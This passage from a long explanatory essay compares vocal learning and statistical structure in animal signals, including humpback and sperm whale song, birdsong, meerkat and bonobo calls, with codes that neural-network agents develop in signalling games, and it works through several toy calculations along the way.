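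Researchers also disagree about whether vocal learning is all-or-none. On the traditional view, an animal either imitates sounds or makes only calls it would develop without hearing them. Others think species differ in degree. Some suboscines and one species of duck seem to learn a little, although biologists usually class suboscines, which are close relatives of songbirds, as non-learners.

If many animals can adjust their calls slightly, songbirds and humans may each have strengthened an old capacity instead of acquiring a new one. The two cases would then be less independent than they look. Lee and colleagues reply that a complex trait can evolve convergently even if species differ by degree. That seems right, since the wings of birds and bats evolved separately even though both began as forelimbs.

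### Song circuits and speech circuits

Vocal learners and non-learners have similar brain pathways for hearing but differ in how the brain controls the voice. According to Lee and colleagues, all the advanced vocal learners examined so far (songbirds, parrots, hummingbirds, bats and humans) have a specialised forebrain pathway for learning and producing sounds.

*Gene regulatory co-option drives birdsong neural circuit specialization* (Marquez, Lagousis and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of this pathway in songbirds. One coordinates breathing and the vocal muscles during song. The other, a loop through the basal ganglia, is especially important while a young bird is learning. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help animals learn movements, and human speech also depends on loops between them and the cortex. Earlier studies cited by Lee and colleagues found that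 vocal regions in humans and in vocal-learning birds share some distinctive patterns of gene activity.

The human and songbird vocal-learning circuits also differ. The human cortex has layers, whereas a bird's song regions are clusters of cells. Humans have two brain areas that control the larynx, one found in all primates and one only in humans. Birds that do not learn their calls largely lack the song regions. Humans and songbirds therefore probably did not inherit a complete vocal-learning circuit from their common ancestor.

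Animals that evolved vocal learning separately may still have inherited some of its components from a common ancestor, as squid and vertebrates did with the eye. Marquez and colleagues measured gene activity in individual brain cells of Bengalese finches. When they excluded the genes distinctive of song neurons, each main type of song neuron closely matched a type in a neighbouring region that has no special role in song. Unlike the song neurons, those neighbouring neurons also resembled neurons in chickens, which do not learn their calls.

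Two genes, *MAFB* and *EMX2*, help explain the difference. They are normally active in other kinds of brain cell, but in finches they are also active in one type of song neuron. When Marquez and colleagues made either gene more active in the brains of chicken embryos, some neurons partly took on the gene activity of song neurons. The experiment shows how a cell type might have changed, but not how a whole circuit arose, since the chickens did not learn to sing. It still supports the idea that songbirds adapted an older movement circuit using genetic programs that already existed.

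Evidence from the gene *FOXP2* also suggests that vocal learning relies on mechanisms that evolved before it. A mutation in this gene causes a speech disorder in humans. Mice with the same mutation have trouble sequencing the syllables of their calls, although Lee and colleagues do not list mice as vocal learners.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether vocal learning requires particular changes to proteins. They compared about 4.5 million positions in the proteins of 48 bird species. At 24 positions, all six vocal learners had evolved the same amino acid (a building block of proteins), which no non-learner had. To see whether this was unusual, the researchers examined 8,238 other sets of six species from three separate lineages. The vocal learners did not have more shared changes than expected from these sets. The number of shared changes in a set depended mostly on how long the ancestors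 of each lineage had been evolving separately.

Some of the genes with shared changes are involved in learning, so natural selection may have favoured a few of those changes. But the comparison shows that a search through millions of positions will find similarities between almost any groups of birds. The similar brain pathways are better evidence, because most other birds do not have them.

### What changes when learners copy learners

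In iterated learning, each learner forms its own version of a behaviour from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next learner. No learner sees the whole history, and usually none sees every signal.

A hypothetical language has words for 100 events, in which ten animals each do ten things. Each learner hears words for only half the events, chosen at random, and has to invent the rest. If the words are unrelated, each has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the next learner and about a 3% chance of surviving five generations. But if all ten words for sleeping animals end in "-ki", a learner will hear about five of them, notice the ending and use it for the other five, so the pattern survives.

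Patterns tend to accumulate in a language even if nobody intends to improve it. A learner who sees a regularity in a few words may mistakenly extend it to others, and the next learner then hears more examples of it. Irregular forms survive best when they are common enough for everyone to hear, which may be why English has kept "went" and "was".

A language can also become easy to learn by using the same word for everything, which makes it useless. In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith had chains of people learn and pass on made-up words for pictures of moving coloured shapes. In some chains, the words became easier to learn because one word came to cover many pictures. When the researchers removed ambiguous words before passing the language on, the words instead developed parts that stood for colour, shape or movement. This compositionality arose only when the language had to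 be learnable and also keep meanings distinct.

### A chain of coloured lights

Wolters, Kirby and Arnon (2025), in *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, removed meaning from the task. They arranged 100 people in ten chains of ten. Each person watched four coloured squares flash in sequence, as in the electronic game Simon, and tried to repeat the sequence on a keyboard. Everyone went through a set of 30 sequences twice. The first person in each chain saw random sequences of 12 flashes, and each later person saw the previous person's second attempts.

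Wolters and colleagues measured error as the number of changes needed to turn an attempt into the original, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The average error fell from 0.43 for the first people in the chains to 0.28 for the last. None of the first people repeated a sequence perfectly, but the last people got 17% right. The sequences had also shrunk to an average of 9.4 flashes, which made them easier, though error fell even after allowing for length. Attempts with fewer than 8 flashes did not count, so people could not succeed by pressing only a few keys.

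The sequences had also become more structured. Wolters and colleagues looked for recurring units with a method based on how infants seem to find words in speech. Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant who hears "prettybaby" has to work out where one word ends. The syllable "pre" often comes before "ty", but many different syllables can follow "ty". A syllable that is harder to predict than the one before it therefore suggests the start of a new word.

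The probability that sound y follows sound x is

P(y | x) = (number of times y follows x) / (number of times anything follows x)

The method divides each probability by the one before it and makes a cut wherever the ratio is very low. Wolters and colleagues used a threshold of 0.41, because only 5% of the ratios in random sequences were lower than that. Suppose that a whale sings a groan, a cry, a whistle, a growl and a chirp, and that its other songs give these made-up probabilities:

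| Transition | Probability | Ratio to previous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Groan to cry | 0.90 | None |
| Cry to whistle | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Whistle to growl | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Growl to chirp | 0.70 | 3.50 |

Only the third transition has a ratio below 0.41, so the method cuts the song between the whistle and the growl. This gives two units, "groan, cry, whistle" and "growl, chirp". In the real experiment, Wolters and colleagues calculated each probability from the two preceding colours instead of one.

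Once the sequences are in units, we can count how often each unit occurs. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, describes the pattern as

f(r) ≈ C / rᵃ

where f(r) is the frequency of the word with rank r, C is a constant, and a is usually close to 1. If a is exactly 1 and the most common word occurs 60 times, the next four will occur 30, 20, 15 and 12 times. On a graph with logarithmic scales, these points lie on a straight line. This uneven distribution helps people find words, perhaps because a learner soon recognises the most common ones and can then tell where their neighbours begin.

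The colour sequences moved towards the same distribution. Wolters and colleagues scored how well the frequencies fitted a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The average score rose from 0.09 in the random sequences to 0.53 in the last ones. People also pressed the next key faster when it was more predictable, so they had learned the probabilities the method relies on.

To check that the method had not created the result, Wolters and colleagues shuffled the colours and looked for units again. The fit was weaker and improved less over the generations. They also kept the original sequences but moved the boundaries to the wrong places. The fit was again weaker, but the difference in how much it improved was only borderline significant, which leaves some doubt about how much of the pattern depends on the particular units the method found.

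### Units in humpback song

Humpback whales learn their songs from one another, so the theory predicts that their songs should have the same structure. Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, tested this with eight years of recordings. After dividing the songs into units with the infant-inspired method, they found that sounds within a unit predicted one another well and that the units' frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution.

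This is good evidence for the theory because the prediction came before the test and could have failed. Whales and humans became vocal learners separately, and neither copied the other's signals. However, both are mammals, and the ability to notice which sounds tend to follow which may be much older than whale song or speech. Whale song could therefore resemble speech because similar brains shaped both. It would also help to apply the same method to inherited calls, because if those had Zipfian units too, learning could not be the explanation.

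The similarity that Arnon and colleagues report concerns only how the units of whale song are arranged. The units have no known meaning, and the researchers do not claim that the whales are talking. Researchers think humpback song probably serves mating or cooperation between males. People produced the same kind of structure when they copied colour sequences from lights that stood for nothing, so such structure does not require meaning.

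### Statistical laws without messages

Zipf also observed that common words tend to be short, a pattern called the law of abbreviation. The usual explanation is that speakers save effort by shortening the words they use most, while listeners need rarer words to be long enough to recognise. If this is right, the pattern should not appear when there is no listener.

The colour sequences people produced did show the pattern, with shorter units being more common, but the random sequences they started from did not. The average correlation between length and frequency was −0.31, and it did not get stronger as the sequences passed down the chain. Wolters and colleagues take this as support for the view that the effort of production alone can create the pattern.

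Even random typing produces something like both of Zipf's laws. A monkey using a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar is 27 times as likely to type any particular one-letter word as any particular two-letter word. Short words will therefore be common and long ones rare, even though the monkey has learned nothing and is not communicating. The shuffled colour sequences are therefore important because they show that the order people gave the colours added something beyond chance.

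Birdsong gives only weak support to the law of abbreviation. Gilman, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Does Zipf's law of abbreviation shape birdsong?*, analysed 11 populations from seven species. Their measure runs from −1, if a bird always uses its shorter phrases more often, to 1, if it always uses its longer phrases more often. The average was −0.071 for birdsong, compared with −0.212 for words in 462 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. So if we pick two of a bird's phrases at random, the longer one will be more common about 46% of the time. The figure is about 39% for human words, and would be 50% if length made no difference.

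The trend matched the law's prediction in ten of the 11 populations, but only one result was statistically significant on its own, and it came from just three birds. Human judgement may also have affected the results. If people notice small differences more easily in long phrases, they may classify one type of long phrase as several, which would make long phrases look rarer than they are.

Gilman and colleagues suggest that the pattern is weak because the parts of a song may not have meanings separate from their sound. English speakers can shorten "television" to "TV" without changing what they refer to. But if a female bird judges a male by how well he sings a difficult phrase, shortening the phrase would change how she judges him.

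Another regularity, Menzerath's law, is that the more parts a sequence has, the shorter each part tends to be. For example, the first vowel of "speedily" is usually shorter than the vowel of "speed". Watson, Zali and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-call intervals, but not call durations, adhere to Menzerath’s Law*, tested the law on 1,676 bouts of calls that 89 wild female meerkats made to placate a dominant female. Calls in longer bouts were slightly longer, which contradicts the law, but the silences between calls were mostly shorter.

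Researchers have found Menzerath's law in music, genes and proteins as well as in languages, so its presence does not indicate a mind, let alone a message. In songbirds, it may come largely from how easy different sounds are to produce. These laws can show that limits on memory and effort have affected signals, but not that anyone is using the signals to refer to something.

### Vowels in the clicks of sperm whales

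Sperm whales, unlike humpbacks, exchange signals in a kind of dialogue. They produce short groups of clicks called codas, and different clans use different sets of codas, which they probably learn. Researchers have traditionally classified codas by the number of clicks and the time between them. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* that the sound of the clicks also varies in a regular way.

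When people produce vowels, the vocal folds make a rapid series of pulses, and the mouth and throat strengthen some frequencies, called formants. A speaker can change "ah" to "ee" by moving the tongue, without changing the pitch. A sperm whale makes clicks by forcing air through structures called phonic lips, and Beguš and colleagues suggest that an air sac next to these lips strengthens some frequencies, as the mouth and throat do in people.

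Researchers analysed 1,214 codas from whales wearing recording tags and found two main types. In one, which they call the *a*-vowel, the clicks have a single strong frequency below 10 kHz, at about 5.8 kHz. In the other, the *i*-vowel, the clicks have two, at about 3.8 and 6.6 kHz. Some codas also change frequency from beginning to end, like the vowel in "boy". Both vowels occur with several of the traditional click patterns. If whales had 20 click patterns and could use either vowel with each, they would have 40 signals instead of 20.

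Another possible explanation is that the vowels are a side effect of diving, since earlier researchers found that the strongest frequencies in sperm whale clicks change with depth. Beguš and colleagues reply that those studies examined the clicks whales use for echolocation, not codas, and that the clicks in a coda are nearly always of one type, whereas a random effect would mix them. But a whale's depth hardly changes during a coda, so an effect of depth would probably not mix them either. Better evidence against this explanation is that a whale can switch from one vowel to the other between successive codas.

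Beguš and colleagues left out 53 codas, a small part of their data, from three whales that produced few codas and no *i*-vowels. The two-vowel pattern therefore does not describe every whale they recorded.

The word "vowel" could also suggest too much. In human languages, changing a vowel can change the meaning of a word, as with "bit" and "bat". Nobody has shown that a coda refers to anything, and Beguš and colleagues accept that the patterns may have some other function or result from a mechanism not yet understood. Codas do identify a whale's clan, much as people's pronunciation of vowels reveals where they come from, but that is a small part of what human vowels do.

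### Bonobos and common descent

Bonobos provide better evidence of meaning than whales do, but weaker evidence of convergence. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) distinguish two kinds of compositionality. In trivial compositionality, the meaning of a combination is the sum of its parts, so a "blond cook" is someone who is blond and a cook. In nontrivial compositionality, one part changes the meaning of the other, so a "bad cook" is someone who is bad at cooking, not a bad person who also cooks.

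According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Mélissa Berthet spent five months recording wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each of 700 recordings, she noted 300 details of the situation, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The researchers used these details to place each call on a five-dimensional map, where calls made in similar situations lie close together. They compared the positions of combinations of calls with those of the separate calls. Four combinations seemed compositional, and three of these had meanings that were more than the sum of their parts.

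A bonobo's "peep" seems to mean something like "I would like to", and a "whistle" something like "let's stay together". Bonobos use a peep followed by a whistle in tense social situations, including sex and displays of dominance. The researchers do not know exactly what the combination means or how its meaning comes from the two calls.

The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggests that such combinations could be idioms, like "break a leg", whose meaning has little to do with breaking or legs. Berthet and her colleagues think this unlikely because the combinations still lie near their parts on the map. The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips questions whether the method measures compositionality at all. He thinks bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, would meet most of its criteria. Applying the method to bacteria would be a good check, since we could learn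 little about language from a test that bacteria pass.

Even if Berthet and colleagues are right, humans and bonobos may not have developed compositionality separately. Simon Townsend, one of the researchers, regards the finding as a clue to what our last common ancestor could do about seven million years ago. Birds are more useful for studying separate development, because earlier studies found trivial compositionality in some species, and our last common ancestor with birds lived much earlier.

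### From animals to extraterrestrials

Kershenbaum, the zoologist who compared wolf howls with dolphin whistles, uses convergence to predict what intelligent aliens would be like. He told Quanta Magazine that any species able to build a spaceship or a radio telescope must share a very large number of ideas among many individuals. A communication system flexible enough for that would probably have no limit on what it could express, and he would call it a language. He is less sure about how aliens would cooperate, because much cooperation on Earth is between genetic relatives, and aliens might be related in some quite different way.

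The preprint *Could a parrot build a spaceship?* (2022) agrees that spacefaring aliens would need a language, but says it might work very differently from ours. It considers a species with very few sounds, which could in principle develop a language because ten sounds can form a million different strings of six. But the species would have to produce and remember long strings accurately to say much.

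The mathematician Golomb (1961), in *Extraterrestrial Linguistics*, was more concerned with how we would recognise a message. He noted that aliens might make whistles, smells and radio waves that carry no information, and communicate by fluttering their appendages. For a first signal, he recommended groups of pulses that count out the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). Such a signal would be too regular to be noise and unlikely to have a natural cause, and the sender would not have to explain symbols for "plus" and "equals". He thought it provincial to expect aliens to care about pi, and he was not certain that they would recognise primes either. Like Minsky's proposal, his relies on shared arithmetic rather than on similarity between languages.

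People often credit Golomb with another argument, though it does not appear in that essay. The argument is that no individual could invent a radio transmitter from nothing, so a species that builds one must have accumulated knowledge over many generations. Its members must therefore be able to learn from others and pass on what they learn, which would give humans and aliens some common ground.

The argument links technology to transmission, and transmission to the effects of iterated learning. If aliens learn their signals from one another and have limited memories, those signals should develop recurring parts. But aliens might accumulate knowledge in other ways. A single creature that lived for 100,000 years could make many discoveries without teaching anyone. A species with perfect memory would also have less need for regular patterns in its signals.

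Kershenbaum suggests looking for statistical signs of language in signals from space, and some researchers have proposed using Zipf's law. It is a poor test for language, because people in the colour-sequence experiments produced a Zipfian distribution without communicating anything. It could also miss a real language, since an efficient code for interstellar messages might remove most of the repetition. A Zipfian signal would still be interesting, but mainly as a reason to look for better evidence of communication.

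The strongest reason for caution is that language is so rare on Earth. Vocal learning seems to have arisen about eight times, and songbirds alone include several thousand species. Songbirds have passed songs between generations for millions of years, but no bird has developed an open-ended language, so imitation and transmission are evidently not enough to produce one. Vocal learning is not necessary either, since deaf communities have created full languages without sound.

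This does not refute Kershenbaum, who claims only that aliens with advanced technology would have language. Humans, the only species on Earth with advanced technology, do have language, but one case cannot show how often a planet with life will produce either.

*Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that even the evidence for convergence on intelligence is misleading. Several lineages have evolved larger brains for their body size, which astronomers such as Frank Drake and Carl Sagan took as a sign that evolution tends towards intelligence. The paper replies that these lineages already shared about three and a half billion years of evolution, which limited how they could evolve afterwards. For example, human-like intelligence probably requires a head, and heads did not evolve repeatedly in unrelated lineages.

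Kershenbaum answers objections of this kind by pointing out that almost all animals descend from the common ancestor of humans and octopuses, so if that ancestry explained intelligence, far more of them should be intelligent. This shows that the shared ancestry is not sufficient for intelligence, but it may still be necessary. Similarly, the wings of birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved from forelimbs inherited from the same early land animals, even though most animals with forelimbs never flew.

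Insects make the evidence that wings can evolve independently much stronger, because they evolved flight without vertebrate forelimbs. Vocal learning has no comparable example. All eight known lineages of vocal learners are vertebrates with the same basic plan of forebrain and basal ganglia, so we cannot infer from them whether a creature with a very different nervous system would learn to imitate sounds.

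## Artificial agents that develop their own codes

Artificial neural networks have no forebrain or basal ganglia, and they share no ancestor with any animal. If networks that had never been exposed to human language developed codes like ours, common descent could not explain the similarity. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) similarly argue that a language model may use the word "I" only because it copies people, whereas agents that start without a language must develop their signals in response to their task. They concede that such agents are still under some human influence, since people design them.

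Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop on their own. Researchers have run simulations of this kind since the 1990s and began using modern neural networks about ten years ago. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) proposed training networks on games in which they must coordinate through messages. One of its questions was which features of an environment lead to codes that resemble human language.

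### One round of a referential game

Most of these experiments use a version of Lewis's signalling game, with neural networks in place of urns. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a speaker has to show a listener which of several objects is the target. Each agent has one small network that turns an object into a list of numbers and another that turns a symbol into a list of the same length. The agent compares the two lists to measure how similar the object and the symbol are. The networks start with random settings, so at first the symbols mean nothing.

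Suppose the scene contains an orange, a red and a blue patch. The speaker sees all three and knows that orange is the target. It has two symbols, with these made-up similarities:

| Symbol | Orange (target) | Red | Blue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The score is the symbol's similarity to the target minus its similarity to the closest rival. Symbol A fits orange better than B does, but it fits red almost as well, so B is the more useful message. The speaker turns the scores into probabilities:

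P(B) = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.2) = 0.69

It then chooses a symbol at random with these probabilities, so it sometimes tries the less promising one. The real agents have 100 symbols and use a smoother version of the subtraction.

Suppose the speaker sends B. The listener sees the patches in a different order and compares each with B using its own networks. If the similarities are 0.5 for orange, 1.0 for red and 0 for blue, the listener chooses red, which is wrong, so the reward R is 0.

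Training then adjusts each agent's networks to reduce a number called the loss. The speaker's loss is

−ln P(symbol sent) × R

Since R is 0, the speaker does not change. If the listener had chosen orange, R would have been 1 and the loss 0.37, and reducing that loss would have made the speaker more likely to send B in similar scenes. This is like adding a ball to an urn after a success. The listener can learn even from failure, because the game reveals the target. Its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the target, here −ln 0.31, or 1.18. Reducing this loss moves B closer to orange in the listener's networks. Neither agent can access the other's networks, so they can learn about each other only from the symbols and the results.

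### Early results

Some early researchers reported that agents trained this way developed codes people could understand. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed how much this depended on the rules of the game. Their agents communicated about 64 objects, which combined four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw the object. The other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, through two one-symbol questions and two one-symbol answers. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

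When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, like a serial number. The agents almost always succeeded with familiar objects but only 25.6% of the time with new ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

Kottur and colleagues then reduced the vocabularies to three question symbols, enough for one per attribute, and 12 answer symbols, enough for one per value. The agents still did not use a separate symbol for each attribute, such as "colour", or each value, such as "blue". The first question identified the pair of attributes wanted, and the two answers together identified one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so an answer had no meaning on its own.

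A code more like human language appeared only after Kottur and colleagues limited the answering agent to four symbols and reset its memory after each question. Because the agent could not remember earlier questions, each answer had to make sense on its own. One question symbol now always meant colour, and one answer to it always meant blue. The agents still made mistakes with new objects, but even their wrong answers to questions about colour were colours.

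*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents follow the law of abbreviation, the tendency of common words to be short. A speaker network had to tell a listener network which of 1,000 inputs it had received, using messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input occurred 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks learned to communicate with over 99% accuracy, but nearly all their messages were long, and the most common inputs had the longest ones. Chaabouni and colleagues note that a large survey of human and animal communication found no system with this reversed pattern.

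The reversal arose because listeners could distinguish long messages more easily, while an extra symbol took the speaker no effort. Before training, speakers had no preference for long messages. They produced symbols at random, which would have given common inputs shorter messages if each input needed a different one. When Chaabouni and colleagues penalised long messages, the agents' codes began to follow the law. People also prefer longer messages in experiments where length takes no extra effort. This fits the results with coloured lights, where the effort of pressing keys seemed to be enough to produce the pattern. Any physical signal takes some energy, so we might reasonably expect brevity in codes elsewhere.

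### How to measure compositionality

The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar meanings have similar messages. Imagine a game with two colours, two shapes and two-letter messages, in which agents might develop either of these codes:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | ac |
| Red square | ad | bd |
| Blue circle | bc | ad |
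| Blue square | bd | bc |

In code 1, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. To calculate the score, we take every pair of objects and count how many attributes differ and how many letters differ:

| Pair | Attributes | Letters in code 1 | Letters in code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
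| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Topographic similarity is the correlation between the attribute column and the letter column. It is 1 for code 1 and −0.5 for code 2. A game this small is a poor test because eight of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects score 1, so a third of random codes would look perfectly compositional.

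Code 2's score also understates how orderly it is. The first letter always gives the shape, and the second gives the colour, except that "c" means red for circles and blue for squares. A listener could learn this rule. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, warn that the standard measures miss more complex kinds of compositionality, including some that human languages use.

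Another measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, asks whether each symbol gives information about only one attribute. The score for a symbol v is

(I₁ − I₂) / H

where I₁ is how much information the number of times v appears gives about the attribute it is most informative about, I₂ is the same for the second most informative, and H is how much that number varies, also measured in bits. The code's score is the average over its symbols. Code 1 scores 1. In code 2, "a" and "b" score 1 because they settle the shape, while "c" and "d" score 0 because neither settles anything alone, so the average is 0.5. This measure also ignores order, so it would treat "ac" and "ca" as equivalent.

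Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) note that few researchers have tried to interpret what agents' messages mean. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, they look directly for rules in the messages. They group messages about images that share an attribute, such as containing a cross, and look for positions where the symbol never changes. They discard positions where the symbol is the same in every group, since those carry no information about the attribute.

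### New combinations without a compositional code

Compositionality matters partly because it lets people talk about things they have never encountered. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a simple test of whether agents that have seen other blue things and other squares can refer to a blue square the first time they see one. Passing this test does not prove that their code is compositional. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), by Chaabouni and colleagues, reports that agents trained on a large enough variety of inputs could refer to new combinations, and that this ability did not correlate with how compositional their code was.

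Chaabouni and colleagues did find that the more compositional a code was, the more easily new agents learned it, even when their networks had a different design. The theory of iterated learning would predict this. However, Kharitonov (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that on some tasks agents learned non-compositional codes just as fast or faster, and used them just as well or better with new inputs.

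The task matters because listeners do not always need a full description. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) notes that some games ask the listener to reconstruct the whole input, while others ask for only part of it or a transformed version. Suppose a listener in the toy game only has to separate red circles and blue squares from the other two objects. The second letter of code 2 is enough for this, whereas a listener using code 1 needs both letters. A mind that needs to describe new things will therefore not necessarily develop a compositional code. Having to teach the code to newcomers may favour a compositional one, but only if the parts of the code match what its users have to do.

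LaCroix (2019), in *Biology and Compositionality*, argues that compositionality is the wrong thing to look for. When he wrote, most of the evidence for it in other animals came from a few species of African forest monkey. If these monkeys had inherited it from their common ancestor with apes, which lived about 25 million years ago, most apes and Old World monkeys should have it too, but LaCroix saw no sign that they did. He concludes that if language evolved gradually, it did not develop from simpler compositional signals. He recommends studying reflexivity instead, which is using existing signals to influence how new ones develop, as people do when they explain a new word with old ones.

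The evidence about apes has changed since LaCroix wrote. If Berthet and colleagues are right about bonobos, at least one ape species combines its calls compositionally. LaCroix also considers only inheritance from a common ancestor, but the monkeys might have developed the ability separately. His evidence about machines has held up better as a warning not to expect compositionality in every artificial agent. He cites an experiment in which a network learned the commands "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" but failed to follow "jump twice". Testing for compositionality is still worthwhile, because both failures and successes are evidence about whether separate minds converge.

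### Messages that are easy to pronounce

*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that agents' codes still often differ systematically from human language in properties such as compositionality and length. Much recent work therefore puts agents under a pressure that human speakers face and checks whether their codes then develop a property of human language.

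Gilberti and colleagues studied how agents build words. They gave the agents only eight distinct characters and limited each message to nine characters, so the agents had to reuse meaningless characters, as spoken languages reuse sounds. The meanings imitated verbs. In one version, the first attribute of each meaning had 42 possible values, like a set of verb roots, and the other two had two and three values, like tense and person.

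The added pressure was a crude stand-in for ease of pronunciation. Gilberti and colleagues numbered the characters and penalised messages with two even or two odd characters side by side. The agents then tended to build messages from unbroken chunks, as English does in "played" ("play" plus "ed"), instead of interleaving the parts, as in "sang", where the vowel marks the tense. A program that searched for recurring chunks divided messages into an average of 3.3 pieces without the penalty and 2.3 with it.

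This result may be less interesting than it looks. The rule cuts the number of possible nine-character messages from about 134 million to 524,288, so longer chunks would recur more often anyway. Gilberti and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but suggest that rules about which sounds can go together may help human learners in a similar way.

The agents also showed a human tendency that the penalty was not meant to produce. Human languages often fuse grammatical attributes, as in the Spanish ending *-amos*, which marks tense, person and number at once, but they rarely fuse a root with its grammar, as English does in "went". In six of the eight codes for the verb-like meanings, tense and person were the pair of attributes that tended most to fuse. If all three pairs were equally likely to rank first, tense and person would do so in six or more codes only about 2% of the time.

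A likely reason is that fusing small attributes adds little to what a learner must remember. Two tenses and three persons need five symbols if kept separate and six if fused, while 42 roots and two tenses need 44 if kept separate and 84 if fused. Any mind with limited memory would face the same constraint, so this is the kind of general cause Minsky had in mind. The evidence is still limited. The codes were on average only borderline cases of fusion by the measure that Gilberti and colleagues devised, and all but one had lower topographic similarity than Spanish and Arabic verbs.

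### Nested meanings

People who hear "old car dealer" have to decide which words belong together. In an earlier study by Daichi Kato and colleagues, artificial listeners that grouped a message's symbols at random communicated surprisingly well, although people do not understand sentences this way. In *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025) suspected that the meanings the agents had to communicate had been too simple. They replaced lists of attributes with strings of properly nested brackets, such as "([])" but not "([)]", and repeated the training 24 times in each setting.

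With one kind of bracket, listeners that grouped at random still did reasonably well, because a listener only has to track how many brackets are open. With four or nine kinds, a listener must also remember the order in which they opened, and random grouping tended to be less accurate than the alternatives. This is relevant to Watumull and Chomsky's claim that counting is a form of Merge. Counting alone is not enough to handle several kinds of bracket, so a mind that has learned to count may still lack what it needs for richer structures.

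In a second experiment, Kato and colleagues returned to lists of attributes and rewarded agents for using predictable messages as well as accurate ones. Random grouping remained accurate, but as messages for familiar meanings became more predictable to these listeners, messages for new meanings became less predictable. Kato and colleagues argue that people avoid the mental effort such unpredictability causes. The first experiment shows that random grouping, which is very unlike human grouping, works less well when meanings are complex, and the second shows that it makes new messages harder to anticipate. Neither shows agents adopting a human way of grouping symbols.

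### Speakers who also listen

In many experiments, some agents only speak and others only listen. Toquebiau and colleagues let every agent do both. To encourage imitation, they also adjusted the listener after each round to make it more likely to use the speaker's symbol in the same situation. They then measured conventionality, the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene.

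The table gives the results for populations of ten agents after two million rounds of picking out one celebrity's face from ten. The last column shows the number of symbols that made up 95% of messages.

| Population | Rounds won | Conventionality | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| Both roles, no imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Fixed roles, no imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

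Having agents alternate between speaking and listening made the biggest difference. When Toquebiau and colleagues added imitation to a population with fixed roles, conventionality rose only to 18.9%. Listeners learned a separate code for each speaker, and speakers had no reason to adopt one another's symbols. An agent that will soon speak has more reason to adopt a symbol it has just heard used successfully. The effect also held in a simpler game with 1,000 agents, where conventionality was 92%.

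Shared conventions made the code easier for newcomers to learn. In populations of 100 agents that communicated about colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 rounds on average to learn a code that had developed without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when the pressure to imitate was strongest. With imitation, the listener had fewer symbols to learn and heard them used more consistently.

The face data reflect some human influence, because people chose the photographs and an existing vision network had already turned them into numbers. The colour game needed no such network, and the contrast there was even greater, at 93.2% conventionality against 5.8% with fixed roles. These results support the idea that taking turns and copying one another can lead a population to a common code, whatever its members are made of, but they do not suggest that two populations would arrive at the same code.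 The agents' concepts also differed from ours; one symbol tended to go with faces that were smiling, young and blond, a combination for which English has no single word. Because each message was a single symbol, the experiment could not test whether role changes or imitation lead to compositionality.

### The search for the most human-like code

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) ran more than 1,100 trials of a referential game. They varied several settings together, such as the size of the vocabulary and the number of attributes, and used the results to choose better settings. To score a code, they trained a small language model on 15 million symbols of it, gave the model a limited amount of human text, and measured how well it then predicted more of that text. Codes scored higher when training on them improved these predictions.

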